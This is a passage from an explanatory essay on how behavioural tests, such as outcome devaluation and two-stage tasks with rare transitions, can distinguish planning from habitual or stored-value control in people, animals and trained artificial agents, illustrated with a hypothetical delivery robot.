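*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025) presents evidence for such a process in mice that learned to respond to sounds. Movement-related dopamine activity in the tail of the striatum, a brain region, strengthened the responses the mice repeated, regardless of their value. This signal alone could not support learning from reward, but it helped stabilize established responses.

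Repetition can therefore be combined with another way of choosing, and may hide a planner. After the decisive test's change, the one-skill planner values "go to B" at 4.8 more than "go to A". If the robot adds a bonus of 5 to "go to A" because it has repeated that drive most, it still goes to room A. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) fits such mixed models to people's choices. In its task, a practised sequence of actions usually succeeds, but some similar-looking trials require a different response. A simpler precaution is to give the robot equal practice at both drives before the test, so that neither has a larger bonus.

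### Selectors that take a goal as input

A reactive selector can look up a response based on both its situation and its current goal. *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum* describes a simulated brain circuit that learned to match plans to combinations of ten situations and four goals. The circuit learned slowly but did better than chance, without using a model of what its plans would lead to.

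How such a selector does in the decisive test depends partly on what it treats as a goal. Suppose the delivery robot's goal is always the parcel currently worth most, and it has learned through long practice to go to room A for parcel X and room B for parcel Y. Once parcel X is worthless, the goal becomes parcel Y and the robot goes to room B without having predicted anything. Swapping the parcels between the rooms instead would reveal the lack of prediction. Parcel X would still be the goal, and the stored response would still send the robot to room A, even though X is now in room B.

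A selector with rooms as goals is harder to tell from a shallow planner. It picks the room with the higher stored value and looks up the drive that goes with it. In the decisive test, the stored values are 0 and 6, so it goes to room B. If the parcels are swapped and it gets enough practice in both rooms, it again picks the better room.

What this selector leaves out is the chance of arriving. Suppose there is a third room, C, where the parcel used to be worth 2. "Go to C" reaches it half the time and otherwise ends in an empty corridor. The experimenter starts the robot inside room C and lets it learn that the parcel there is now worth 14. A one-skill planner computes 0.5 × 14 = 7 for "go to C", which is less than 9.6, and carries on going to room A. The selector compares 14 with 10 and goes to room C. (A plain reactive selector also stays with room A here, so the result is informative only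 about a robot that has already passed the decisive test.)

An upper level with a successor representation can also pass, since it multiplies its stored visit predictions by the new rewards. *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* (Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to this in people. In the experiment, 38 participants chose among four cities that each held fixed numbers of three kinds of gem, and they saw a list of selling prices before every choice. During training, the same two cities were always best. The experimenters then introduced new price lists, under which the other two cities were best, and gave no feedback.

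Participants still chose one of the two familiar cities on 68.8% of these trials, though a full planner with perfect knowledge would have switched. When they chose a familiar city, they picked the more profitable of the two 92.9% of the time, so they weren't just repeating old choices. Hall-McMaster and colleagues conclude that people store what their successful strategies yield, then apply the new prices only to those.

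A planner with gaps in its knowledge could behave similarly. Participants had chosen each of the neglected cities on only about 6.5% of training trials, or roughly three times per round. In the experiment, the best city earned only $10 to $20 more than the better familiar one, on totals of $90 to $250. Poor memory of the neglected cities would be enough to make someone miss a difference that small.

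### Changes the agent has met before

An agent can learn the pattern when its environment switches back and forth. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits*, simulated agents that learn such a pattern in a task with two first actions, each of which usually leads to its own second state. One second state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials.

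The simplest of these agents uses the last trial as a cue. A reward in the first state prompts one action, and a reward in the second state prompts the other. If there was no reward, the responses are reversed. Another agent can't observe which state is currently the good one, so it keeps a belief about this and updates it after every trial. It gives a fixed response to that belief and, like the first agent, doesn't predict where an action will lead.

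In the delivery robot's world, the hidden fact would be which room currently has the good parcel supply. Suppose a collection succeeds 80% of the time in the good room and 20% in the other, and the robot starts 95% sure that room A is the good one. Each failed collection in room A divides the odds that A is the good room by four, because failure is four times as likely in the bad room. The robot's confidence in room A falls to 83% after one failure, 54% after two and 23% after three. If the experimenter then carries it to the hall, it goes to room B, because it learned to go there when room A is bad.

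In the simulations, the agent that tracked the hidden fact earned about as much reward as the planner, and its choices followed almost the same pattern. Akam and colleagues think this strategy takes long practice to acquire, so it is less likely in people who do around 200 trials and know the rules beforehand than in heavily trained animals. They also describe a version that chooses among skills. For example, someone who has driven home from work for years may simply know which route is best in rush hour and which is best at other times.

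The simplest safeguard is to test the robot on the first change it has ever encountered, since it can't have learned a response to it. With an animal that needs many rounds of testing, the experimenter can also occasionally change where the first actions lead. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses a task of this kind. In such a task, the reward's location alone doesn't indicate which first action is right, so a fixed response to that location stops working. A planner that keeps its model up to date can still choose well. An agent could in principle learn a response to every combination of where the reward is and where the first actions currently lead, but it would have far more to learn.

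### Replay before the first choice

A reactive selector can also correct its stored values before it has to choose. After the experimenter has devalued room A, the robot might replay old drives from the hall while idle. If α is 0.1, each replayed drive that ends in room A lowers the stored value of "go to A" by 10%, from 9.6 to 8.6, 7.8, 7.0 and 6.3. Four replays on the way back to the hall are enough to make it switch.

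Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014), in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, looked for this process with a close human counterpart of the decisive test. It had four phases:

1. Participants made 20 choices between two pictures and learned that the first led to a green screen and the second to a blue one.
2. They made 20 more choices, now for money. The first picture paid 2 cents and the second 1 cent, and the trial ended there.
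3. They made 30 choices that started on the green or blue screen. Green offered 1 or 2 cents, blue 10 or 25.
4. They made 10 choices between the original two pictures, without seeing what they earned.

Over both steps, the second picture was now worth up to 26 cents and the first up to 4. But the final phase paid only for the first step, so someone who planned with a correct understanding of that phase should have stayed with the first picture, as should someone who used stored values without replay. Someone who replayed the first step during the third phase would have raised the second picture's stored value and carried it into the final phase.

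Many people switched to the second picture. In the first experiment, with 119 participants, its share of choices rose from 12% to 56%. Among those who had to count tones during the third phase, it rose from 11% to 41%, a significantly smaller shift. In the second experiment, extending that phase from 30 to 50 trials removed the disadvantage of counting tones.

Rest had a similar effect. In the third experiment everyone counted tones, and half of the 106 participants then sat quietly for three minutes listening to piano music by Prokofiev. The rested group went from 11% to 54% and the other group from 12% to 40%. The participants got no new information during the rest, so Gershman and colleagues suggest that they used the time to replay what they had learned. Recovery from the counting task might also explain some of the difference.

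The last experiments moved the tone counting to the final phase, where it should have disrupted anyone planning at that point, but it made no detectable difference. This result is fairly good evidence against elaborate planning at the moment of choice, but weaker evidence against looking one step ahead. Recalling that the second picture leads to the blue screen, and that blue pays well, may take so little effort that people can do it while counting tones.

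Brain recordings support the idea that replay during pauses matters. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, 24 people learned a two-stage task with faces at one stage and scenes at the other. They then relearned only the second stage, with three 30-second rests. During the rests, the researchers looked for brain activity typical of the first stage's pictures, which people had not seen since the original learning. People with more of this activity changed their first choice more when the rewards had changed (a correlation of 0.54), but not in control rounds (−0.13). This is a correlation across a small group, and something else, such as how engaged people were, could have increased both.

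### Planners with a wrong model

A planner can fail the decisive test because it has misunderstood the situation. Suppose the robot treats being carried into room A as a special case, and assumes that parcels it collects after driving there itself still earn their reward. It computes 9.6 for "go to A" as usual and sets off for the worthless room. It makes the same first choice as the reactive selector, even though it predicted and compared results before choosing.

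The reverse can happen too. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have planned as though the second step still counted, which would produce the switch to the second picture without any replay. The original instructions made this mistake easy by telling people to consider the screen each picture led to. In one of the last experiments, new instructions stated that earnings in the final phase did not depend on second-stage choices. People switched about as much as before, so a simple misreading of the instructions probably doesn't fully explain the switching.

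An agent's model can also be wrong for a while because the agent learns some things more slowly than others. Musial and colleagues simulated a planner that corrected 90% of an error about rewards at each step but only 30% of an error about where actions lead. A robot that looks two skills ahead and learns at the 30% rate would still think, after one collection in each room, that the swapped parcels were 70% likely to be in their old places. It would value room A at 8.8 and room B at 7.2, so it would go to room A. After a second collection in each room, the values would be 7.96 and 8.04, and it would go to room B.

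### The rivals side by side

Four tests together distinguish more of these agents than the decisive test does by itself. Each one starts with a freshly trained robot and records its first choice:

1. Room value: the decisive test, in which the robot collects parcel X in room A without reward.
2. Parcel value: the robot receives parcel X at the loading dock without reward and doesn't visit either room.
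3. Swap: the experimenter exchanges the parcels, and the robot collects several times in each room.
4. New skills: the experimenter describes two lifts that the robot has never used. The red one reaches room A with probability 0.9 and room B otherwise, and the blue one does the opposite. Only the lifts are available.

An asterisk marks an entry that depends on an added assumption.

| Upper level | Room value | Parcel value | Swap | New skills |
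|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-skill planner | room B | room A | room B* | red |
| Two-skill planner | room B | room B | room B* | red |
| Reactive selector | room A | room A | room A | either |
| Value-free habit | room A | room A | room A | either |
| Selector with parcels as goals | room B | room B | room A | either* |
| Selector with rooms as goals | room B | room A | room B* | either* |
| Stored visit predictions | room B* | room B* | room A* | either* |
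| Recognition of a hidden state | room B* | room A* | room B* | either |
| Selector with replay | room B* | room B* | room B* | red* |
| One-skill planner that discounts carried visits | room A | room A | room A | red |

The room-value entries follow from the calculations above, with three assumptions. Recognition of a hidden state works only if similar changes happened during training, and replay works only if the robot has time for about four drives. An upper level with stored visit predictions passes only because parcel X itself has lost its reward. If the experimenter instead made room A worthless by emptying its shelves, the predictions would still include holding parcel X, and the robot would go to room A.

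The parcel-value test again separates the one-skill planner from the two-skill planner. Like the one-skill planner, the selector with rooms as goals relies on the old value of 10 for room A, while the selector with parcels as goals changes its goal. A robot that uses stored visit predictions passes if it attaches reward to the parcel. The agent that recognises hidden states goes to room A unless its training cues included bad parcels at the dock. Replay helps only if the robot simulates collecting the parcel at its new value, because replaying the old collection exactly as it happened would include the old reward of 10 and keep room A's value high.

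The swap doesn't change the value of either parcel, so the plain selector and the selector with parcels as goals stay with room A. The one-skill planner and the selector with rooms as goals switch only after about seven collections in each room. The two-skill planner switches once it has learned where the parcels are now. Stored visit predictions fail here if reward belongs to the parcels. A robot that recognises hidden states needs earlier experience of swaps, and a robot that uses replay needs time to propagate the new room values back to the hall.

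For the lifts, a planner puts the description into its equation and gets 9.6 for red and 6.4 for blue. The planner that misunderstood being carried passes here, since nothing in the test involves carrying it into a room. A selector has no stored response to either lift and can only guess. Both lifts are new, so a preference for novelty doesn't help it. But it would still pick red half the time, so the experimenter should repeat the test with other pairs of new skills. A selector that guesses has a 1 in 32 chance of picking correctly five times in a row.

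The asterisks in the last column mark agents that can make further use of the description. A selector with goals might have learned from many earlier descriptions to pick whichever option mentions its goal. An agent with stored visit predictions could start from the described ending and add the visits that usually follow, but it would then be predicting the result of one skill. A replaying selector could simulate the lifts before the choice and store the results. The new-skill test also can't be run on rats, because it requires either an agent that can take in a description or a program into which the experimenter can insert a skill model.

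### Controls

If one first choice per subject is too little data, the experimenter can hide the results for a short series of choices, so the selector still can't relearn from them. Gershman and colleagues did this for ten choices and found no change between the first five and last five.

Preventing replay is harder. In a program, the experimenter can switch off all learning between the change and the choice. With people, a short interval and a distracting task leave less opportunity for replay, but a distraction during the relearning may stop them from noticing the change. In the first of the tone-counting experiments, people who counted tones chose the better picture on 70% of third-phase trials, compared with 84% for those who didn't. The experimenter should therefore check what subjects have learned by letting them choose inside the room, where no drive is involved.

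Testing on unfamiliar combinations helps tell a planner from an agent that has learned a response to each case. *Generalizing to generalize* uses navigation tasks that vary what the goals are worth separately from how actions move the player. A robot's trainer could similarly vary the parcels' values and the room layout separately, and keep some pairings for the test. A planner can handle those pairings by combining what it knows about values and layout, while an agent that looks up whole combinations has no entry for them. However, a neural network may also handle a new pairing without planning, by generalising from similar ones.

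Before testing a real subject, the experimenter should simulate every competing model on the exact design and fit all the models to each simulated set of choices. If the fitting often identifies a simulated selector as a planner, it can't be trusted on real subjects. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) showed that fairly small changes to a common task made agents with only stored values produce the pattern that researchers usually take as evidence of planning.

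Akam and colleagues traced one such error in their own simulations. When an agent with only stored values picks the better action, the gap between its values tends to be larger, and that action is more likely than the other to lead to a reward by the usual route. The agent ignores the route, but it looks sensitive to it when the analysis counts how often it repeats its choice after each kind of trial. The false pattern disappeared once the analysis allowed for whether the previous choice had been the better one. Agents that used rewards as cues or tracked a hidden state still looked like planners after that correction. Fitting models did separate the hidden-state agent from the planner, but with ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, and Akam and colleagues expect the separation to be harder with real subjects.

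### Pairs that behaviour cannot separate

A selector that replays before every choice, as fast as a planner plans, behaves identically to the planner in all four tests. Varying the pause or adding a distraction separates them only if replay takes noticeable time. If the robot replays after it reaches the hall, in response to the choice it faces, it is doubtful that the two differ at all, because the robot is then using a model at the moment of choice to predict what each drive would lead to.

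The selector with rooms as goals raises a similar problem. It fails the test with room C because it ignores the chance of arriving. It will pass if its designer adds a stored chance of success for each drive and multiplies it by the room's value. But a stored chance of reaching a room is part of a skill model, and the multiplication is part of the planning equation, so the modified selector is a planner over skills with differently named parts.

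Wrong models are the hardest explanation to rule out, because a critic can always propose another one. A planner that wrongly believes room A is worth 10 whenever it drives there will behave like a reactive selector until that belief changes. No list of first choices can exclude every such belief. An experimenter can only rule out particular ones, for example by asking people what they think the room is worth or by reading the value from a program's memory.

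## Experiments that separated the levels in people

The decisive test gives only one informative choice per round of retraining. Psychologists can collect hundreds from one person with a task in which a choice occasionally leads somewhere unusual. The person's next choice depends on whether they use their knowledge of where each choice normally leads.

### Common and rare transitions

Daw and colleagues introduced this two-stage task in 2011, and Kool and colleagues describe a space-travel version. On each trial, the participant picks one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its own planet with probability 0.7 (a common transition) and to the other planet with probability 0.3 (a rare transition). On either planet, the participant then chooses between two aliens, either of which may give treasure. The chances of treasure drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants have to keep learning.

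Suppose the left ship usually flies to the green planet and the right ship to the yellow one. A participant takes the left ship, lands on the yellow planet by a rare transition and gets treasure there. If a participant who plans raises their estimate of the yellow planet's value by 0.1, the planning equation adds 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 to the right ship's value and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 to the left ship's, so they lean towards switching ships. A participant who relies on stored values raises only the value of the ship they took, so they lean towards taking it again.

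The predictions for the next first choice are:

| Previous trial | Stored values | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| treasure after a common transition | repeat | repeat |
| treasure after a rare transition | repeat | switch |
| no treasure after a common transition | switch | switch |
| no treasure after a rare transition | switch | repeat |

Stored values produce this pattern only if the treasure affects the value of the ship immediately. Morris and Cushman (2019) point out in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* that the simple correction rule changes the value of the alien first, and the change reaches the ship only on a later trial. Their simulated agents therefore also use an eligibility trace, a rule that passes part of the error at the second choice straight back to the first.

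Researchers measure the two patterns separately. The habit signature is a general tendency to repeat the first choice more often after a reward. The planning signature is an interaction in which a reward increases repetition more after a common transition than after a rare one. People usually show both. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants had to remember two numbers during some trials. On those trials, participants showed a strong habit signature and almost no planning signature.

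Someone who plans little in this task may still be able to plan. Kool and colleagues simulated agents that planned to different degrees and found that those that planned more did not systematically earn more, so people have little reason to make the effort in this task.

The two stages are successive choices, not two levels. The task can provide evidence about levels only if people sometimes choose both responses together, as a unit.

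### Two presses as one unit

In earlier versions of the task, the pictures participants chose between switched sides, so no pair of key presses had a consistent meaning. Dezfouli and Balleine used fixed keys in their 2013 experiment, so people could learn sequences of presses. Fifteen people completed 270 trials each. They pressed a left or right key, saw one of two slot machines, and then pressed one of the same two keys to try for money. Each first press led to its usual machine 70% of the time. Each key on each machine paid out with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.2, and these probabilities changed at random during the session.

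The first presses showed both the habit signature (a coefficient of 0.61, p < 0.001) and the planning signature (0.41, p < 0.001). These and the other coefficients for choices below come from logistic regressions, in which zero means no effect.

Dezfouli and Balleine show that planning alone could produce both signatures if people plan over action sequences as well as single presses. The usual explanation is that people combine planning with stored values. Suppose someone has tried the sequence "left, right" ten times and won money five times. They try it again and win, which raises their estimate of its chance of paying out from 5 in 10 to 6 in 11. This calculation doesn't include which slot machine they passed on the way, so the estimate rises just as much after a rare transition as after a common one. The person becomes more likely to start with the left key again, which is the habit signature,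 even though they compared predicted results before choosing. On trials when the same person chooses a single press, they take the machines into account and show the planning signature.

The two explanations make different predictions about the second press. If stored values control the first press, the second should depend on what the machine on the screen has paid before. If the person is running "left, right" as a unit, they should press the right key whichever machine appears. Dezfouli and Balleine therefore looked at trials where the machine differed from that of the previous trial. People tended to repeat their second press if the previous trial had paid out and they had also repeated their first press (interaction 1.02, p < 0.008). A payout alone had no significant effect, which counts against the idea that people simply repeated a key that had paid out on the other machine.

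The reaction times also fit the sequence explanation. When people repeated their first press after a payout, they made the second press faster if it completed the old sequence than if it broke the sequence. Dezfouli and Balleine found no such difference after unrewarded trials, so the delay probably did not come just from switching keys. They tested the two kinds of trial separately, but Morris and Cushman later compared them directly in a similar task and confirmed that they differed.

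Some of the slow presses may come from people who started a sequence and then stopped it. Dezfouli and Balleine compare this to tasks in which people must cancel a response they are about to make, and suggest that planning can override the sequence if it identifies the better press in time. If so, people may be able to interrupt even a two-press sequence.

They also compared two families of models, one that mixes planning with stored values and one in which planning selects sequences. The comparison favoured the sequence family with a probability of about 0.99.

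The repeated presses on a different machine are good evidence that people run sequences. The evidence that planning is the only other process involved is weaker. Dezfouli and Balleine accept that stored values could operate alongside the sequences, although their data can be explained without them. They also leave open whether people select a sequence by predicting its chance of paying out, as a planner would, or by looking up a stored value for it, as a reactive selector would.

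### Replacing wins with points

Morris and Cushman noticed that sequences can imitate habit only if the planner's description of how a trial ended leaves out the route. When the prize is all or nothing, the planner needs only two end states, "money" and "no money". After finishing a sequence, it may therefore know that it won without taking into account that the transition was rare.

In their first experiment, Morris and Cushman awarded participants from −5 to 5 points. A participant who described endings only by the number of points would need 11 end states and 44 changing probabilities. It is much simpler to give each second-stage option its own end state, such as "green, left", and track that state's value. Morris and Cushman encouraged this by showing on the final screen which option the participant had taken.

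With these end states, a planner over sequences no longer shows the habit signature. In this task, the left key led to a green screen and the right key to a yellow one, each with probability 0.8. Suppose the planner runs "right, left", reaches the green screen by a rare transition and earns more than usual. If the estimated value of "green, left" rises by 1 point, the planner adds 0.8 to the value of the sequence "left, left" and only 0.2 to that of "right, left". It then becomes more likely to start with the left key, just as a planner over single presses would. Morris and Cushman simulated 1,000 planners over sequences, which showed the habit signature when there were only two end states but not when each option had its own (p = 0.57).

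They then analysed 96 people, who each completed 125 trials. The habit signature was still there (0.16, p < 0.0001), along with the planning signature (0.29, p < 0.0001). People also repeated their second presses, as Dezfouli and Balleine had found (0.11, p < 0.0001), so they were still using sequences. But planning over those sequences could not explain the habit signature.

Each extra point made people more likely to repeat their first press, so they don't seem to have simply sorted the points into good and bad results. This argument would fail if they had.

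Another objection, harder to answer with this experiment, is that a planner might stay on autopilot until after the points appeared, then credit them to the sequence without noticing where it had led. Morris and Cushman think this unlikely, since the final screen stayed up for several seconds. They also question whether such a process would count as planning, because it would credit a sequence for a reward regardless of the transitions, which is how a reactive selector learns.

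### A rare state that both keys can reach

The second experiment tested directly whether people select sequences by planning or by stored values. The left key still usually led to the green state and the right key to the yellow one. On the other 20% of trials, either key led to a new red state, where both keys gave the same number of points. For a planner, the values of the two first presses are

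Q(left) = 0.8 V(green) + 0.2 V(red)

Q(right) = 0.8 V(yellow) + 0.2 V(red)

The red state adds the same amount to the value of both keys, so finding many points there gives a planner no reason to prefer either one. It also gives no reason to prefer any of the four possible sequences, because each has a 20% chance of passing through the red state. But if someone presses the left key and then finds many points in the red state, the stored value of the left key rises and that of the right key doesn't.

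Morris and Cushman analysed data from 197 people. The more points people received in the red state, the more likely they were to repeat their first press (0.20, p < 0.0001). Stored values therefore seemed to influence the first press.

If people also selected whole sequences by stored value, a good result in the red state should have made them repeat the sequence. Morris and Cushman again checked whether people who repeated their first press after a good result also repeated their second press in a different state. They found this pattern after common transitions but not after rare ones (0.022, p = 0.27). For rare transitions, the data were 41 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one (Bayes factor 41). The effect also differed clearly between common and rare transitions (three-way interaction 0.44, p < 0.0001).

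Reaction times showed the same difference between common and rare transitions, but the evidence that the effect was absent after rare transitions was weaker, with a Bayes factor of 2.5.

Morris and Cushman conclude that people select sequences by planning, while stored values influence their choice of single presses. Another possible reason for the missing effect is that participants, knowing their second press made no difference in the red state, paid little attention to it and learned little about the sequence as a whole.

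Morris and Cushman describe single presses as a lower level of the hierarchy. Single presses are smaller units than sequences, but someone starting a trial can choose either one, so both are options for the upper level. The experiment therefore suggests that one upper level can evaluate different options by different methods, using planning for sequences and relying partly on stored values for single presses. It doesn't show an upper level that plans and a lower level that runs on stored values.

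### Conflicting model fits

Morris and Cushman also fitted five models to all the choices in each experiment. The table gives the estimated probability that each model was the most common among participants. "Mixed" means a combination of planning and stored values.

| How people choose single presses | How they choose sequences | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed | no sequences | 0.40 | 0 |
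| planning | planning | 0 | 0 |
| mixed | planning | 0 | 1 |
| planning | mixed | 0 | 0 |
| mixed | mixed | 0.60 | 0 |

Every model with any support uses stored values for single presses, but the results for sequences differ between the first and second experiments. In the second, the best model selects sequences only by planning. In the first, that model has no support, and a model without any sequences does fairly well.

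Morris and Cushman trust the patterns in the choices more than the fits, and point out that they designed only the second experiment to show how people select sequences. That is reasonable, but the same fitting method produced very different results for two similar tasks, so the near-certain result in the second experiment should add little confidence.

They also caution that the missing effect after rare transitions doesn't rule out people selecting sequences by stored value in other tasks. People almost certainly do this in some cases, because even a single key press consists of many smaller movements.

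A mistaken belief could also explain why the red state influenced first presses. Someone who had just reached it with the left key might think that the left key was now more likely to lead there again. A planner who believed this would return to the left key after a good result. Morris and Cushman told participants repeatedly that the chances never changed. They also excluded 84 people who said afterwards that they hadn't believed this or hadn't believed that both keys in the red state gave the same points. They acknowledge that some of the remaining 197 may still have had such beliefs.

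Planning with a wrong model could also explain the results of the first experiment. A participant might have thought that a rare transition from the left key and a common transition from the right key led to different places. Morris and Cushman reply that people show more of the habit pattern when they are busy with another task, and less when more money is at stake. This makes sense if the pattern comes from relying on stored values to save effort, but planning with a wrong model saves no obvious effort. They present this as a reason to doubt the wrong-model explanation and don't claim to have excluded every wrong model.

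### Choosing a goal by habit

Cushman and Morris had already tested the reverse arrangement in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*. They asked whether people choose a goal by its stored value and then plan how to reach it, as the journalist does when he decides to get interviews.

Kool and colleagues describe one version of the experiment, in which each trial offered two of four first-stage options. Options 1 and 3 usually led to a blue state, and the other two to a red state. Every option also had the same small chance of leading to a green state.

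Suppose a participant picks option 1, ends up in the green state and gets a large reward there, then has to choose between options 3 and 4 on the next trial. A full planner has no reason to change its preference between them, because both are equally likely to lead to the green state. Stored option values would not change the preference either, since only the value of option 1 has risen. But choosing option 1 also shows that the participant was trying to reach the blue state. If the reward raised the stored value of that goal, the participant should now prefer option 3, which also leads to the blue state.

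Cushman and Morris found support for this arrangement in several versions of the task. If a reward changes someone's preference between two options they didn't take, that is good evidence that they store values for goals. The evidence that they then plan how to reach the goal is weaker. Reaching the blue state takes only one response, so a participant could have memorised which options go with which colour. That participant would be a selector that takes a goal as input, at least at the lower level.

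The mistaken belief that Morris and Cushman discuss in their later paper could also matter here. A participant might choose option 3 because they think that aiming for the blue state has become a good way to reach the green one.

The two papers seem to disagree about the upper level, since people chose goals by stored value in one and sequences by planning in the other. Differences between the tasks may explain some of this disagreement. In the 2019 experiments, the keys always had the same positions, so fixed sequences were easy to learn. In the earlier task, the available options changed from trial to trial but the goals stayed the same, so it made sense to attach a value to a goal. Morris and Cushman leave open when stored values operate on larger units. Answering this would require an experiment in which the same people could use both goals and sequences.

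### Longer sequences under time pressure

The sequences in these tasks have only two presses, and people get little practice with any one of them. In *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*, Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues (2023) gave 100 people much more practice with a longer sequence. On most trials, a target appeared in one of four boxes and the participant had 600 milliseconds to press the matching key. In half of the blocks, the targets followed a repeating order of 12 positions, which participants were not told about. Each participant completed 6,720 trials over two days.

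On about 15% of trials, two targets appeared and the participant could choose either one. Two of the boxes gave a point 80% of the time and the other two 20% of the time. Participants knew which boxes were better and were told to choose them. In the blocks with the repeating order, one of the two targets was always the next in the sequence, so the practised press could agree or conflict with the better choice.

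On the second day, people chose the better box 84.0% of the time when there was no repeating order, 90.7% when the sequence agreed with the better choice, and 68.1% when it conflicted. The gap between agreement and conflict grew from about 10 percentage points on the first day to 23 on the second. The gap was also larger in people who had become faster at the sequence (a correlation of 0.54 on the second day).

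People still broke the sequence on most trials where it conflicted with the better choice, which they should not have been able to do if the 12 presses had become a single unit that runs to its end. Frölich and colleagues suggest that a higher-level process may interrupt the sequence when two targets appear, but they did not design the task to test this.

When both boxes were equally good, people followed the sequence only 50.1% of the time, about what chance would produce, even though following it would have been the easy way to decide. When both boxes were bad, they followed it 64.2% of the time and took longer to respond. Frölich and colleagues speculate that people first try to decide by comparing the rewards, and follow the sequence only when time is running out.

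The task may not require much planning. The better boxes never changed, so participants could learn a fixed preference for them and rely on it instead of planning. Their choices may not even have depended on reward. In pilot studies, participants often ignored the reward probabilities until Frölich and colleagues added more detailed instructions, a comprehension test, and reminders. The experiment is therefore better evidence of conflict between a practised sequence and an instruction than between habit and planning.

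*Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) replicated the main results in 60 people with a revised version of the task. Several of the same researchers worked on it, so the replication isn't independent. The correlation between speed on the sequence and the gap in choices was 0.65.

The new study also modelled how the practised sequence influences a choice. For each possible press a, it calculated a habit strength from the two presses before it:

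R(a) = (times a followed those two presses) / (times any press followed them)

If someone had made the same two presses 100 times before and pressed the left-most key next on 90 of those occasions, that key's habit strength would be 0.9. Models with this term fitted the data better than models based only on learned rewards. This supports the idea that repetition matters, but the formula works without an upper level that selects a sequence. Each press depends only on the two before it, so a long sequence could emerge from many small habits.

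For 30 of the 60 participants, there was substantial evidence that the sequence had a different influence, usually a weaker one, when it conflicted with the better choice. For 7 participants, the simpler model with a constant influence did better. Across the group, the two models fitted about equally well, given the uncertainty in the comparison. People may therefore differ in how well they can hold back a practised sequence, but it is too early to divide them into two types.

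### From key presses to learned skills

Most learned skills in artificial agents respond to the current state, unlike the sequences in Dezfouli and Balleine's task. Dezfouli and Balleine point out that if people had habits that responded to each new state, their second presses would look the same as those of someone who doesn't use sequences.

Looking for a repeated second action is therefore a poor test of whether an artificial agent uses skills. A delivery robot that ends up in the wrong room will look for the parcel that is there, whether or not its upper level chose the whole delivery as a unit. Reaction times also help little, because a person saves time by not making a second decision, but a robot's policy usually does the same amount of computation at every step of a skill.

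The rare state that both choices can reach is more useful. Suppose each of the robot's drives now reaches the intended room with probability 0.8, the other room with probability 0.1, and a third room, C, with probability 0.1. The parcel in each room is usually worth 8, so each drive is worth 8. The robot chooses "go to A", reaches room C and collects a parcel worth 28.

A reactive selector with α at 0.1 and a full eligibility trace raises its stored value for "go to A" to 8 + 0.1 × (28 − 8) = 10, while "go to B" stays at 8. Under the choice rule from the devaluation example, it chooses "go to A" 73% of the time on the next trip. A planner over skills, even one that looks only one skill ahead, raises its value for room C, but this adds the same amount to both drives, so it chooses each of them half the time. The experimenter can therefore distinguish a shallow planner from a reactive selector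 without any retraining, but needs many trips to tell 73% from 50%.

This prediction holds even if the internal policy responds to everything the robot senses during the drive, as long as the skill ends in room C equally often whichever drive the robot chose.

Without the selector's eligibility trace, the robot shows no preference until a later drive ends in room C, so an experimenter who looks only at the next choice could mistake the robot for a planner.

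The experimenter can also reuse the idea of two options that share a goal. If the robot has a second skill for reaching room A, perhaps by a different corridor, the experimenter can offer only that skill and "go to B" on the next trip. A selector that stores a value for the goal "room A" will prefer the second skill, but one that stores a value for each skill will have no new preference.

A planner that is still learning where its skills lead can fail this test, much like a person who expects the last rare transition to happen again. If the robot updates its skill model with α = 0.1, the trip to room C raises the predicted chance of ending there from 0.1 to 0.19. If it expects the parcel in room C to be worth 28, it computes a value of 11.8 for "go to A" and 10 for "go to B", and chooses "go to A" 71% of the time. The experimenter can avoid this by switching off learning in the skill model.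 If the model averages over all past runs, 1,000 practice drives would also prevent the failure, because one more trip to room C would then add less than 0.02 to the difference in value between the two drives.

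## Behavioural tests on trained artificial agents

People and rats keep learning during an experiment, so they can discover that an outcome has lost its value. Most neural networks learn only during training, and their weights, the numbers that store what they have learned, stay fixed afterwards. A delivery robot run by such a network could collect the worthless parcel X from room A a hundred times and still set off from the hall for room A. This would not be evidence against planning, because collecting the parcel could not change what the network has learned. The tester first has to get the parcel's new value into the network.

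### Four ways to deliver a change

The tester can briefly resume training near the change, for example inside room A. This is the closest equivalent to what experimenters do with rats, but networks often need far more experience. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a learning program that steered a model car needed about 10,000 steps to adapt to one isolated change in how the car moved. Each update also alters connections that the network uses elsewhere. If the robot's first choice in the hall changes, the cause may be a planner using the new value of room A or a side effect of the training. If the choice stays the same, the robot may have trained too little or forgotten what room B is worth.

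An agent will also miss some changes unless the tester places it right next to them. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes a grid world where stepping on lava at first costs a point and ends the attempt, but later becomes safe. An agent that has learned to avoid lava has no reason to step on it and discover the change.

A second method is to change the network's goal input from "fetch X" to "fetch Y". The change takes effect immediately and does not alter the weights, but the tester is then making the upper level's decision. A selector whose goals are parcels would go to room B without predicting anything. The test is more informative if the input lists the value of each parcel and the tester uses lists that did not appear in training.

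Networks with memory can register a change without updating their weights. A recurrent network carries activity from one step to the next, and a language model can reread earlier text. The tester lets the robot collect the worthless parcel, then carries the robot to the hall without resetting its memory. If the robot now chooses room B, but chooses room A again once the tester clears the memory, the memory must have carried the information. The robot may still not be planning, because a network that encountered many worthless parcels in training may have learned which drive to start after encountering one.

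In *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Palafox and Fridovich-Keil (2026) use a second network that reads a few episodes from a new environment and generates small adjustments to the weights of the agent's predictive model. With only seconds of data, this worked better than either further training or memory alone. But the second network had trained on related environments, so it may also be recognising a familiar kind of change.

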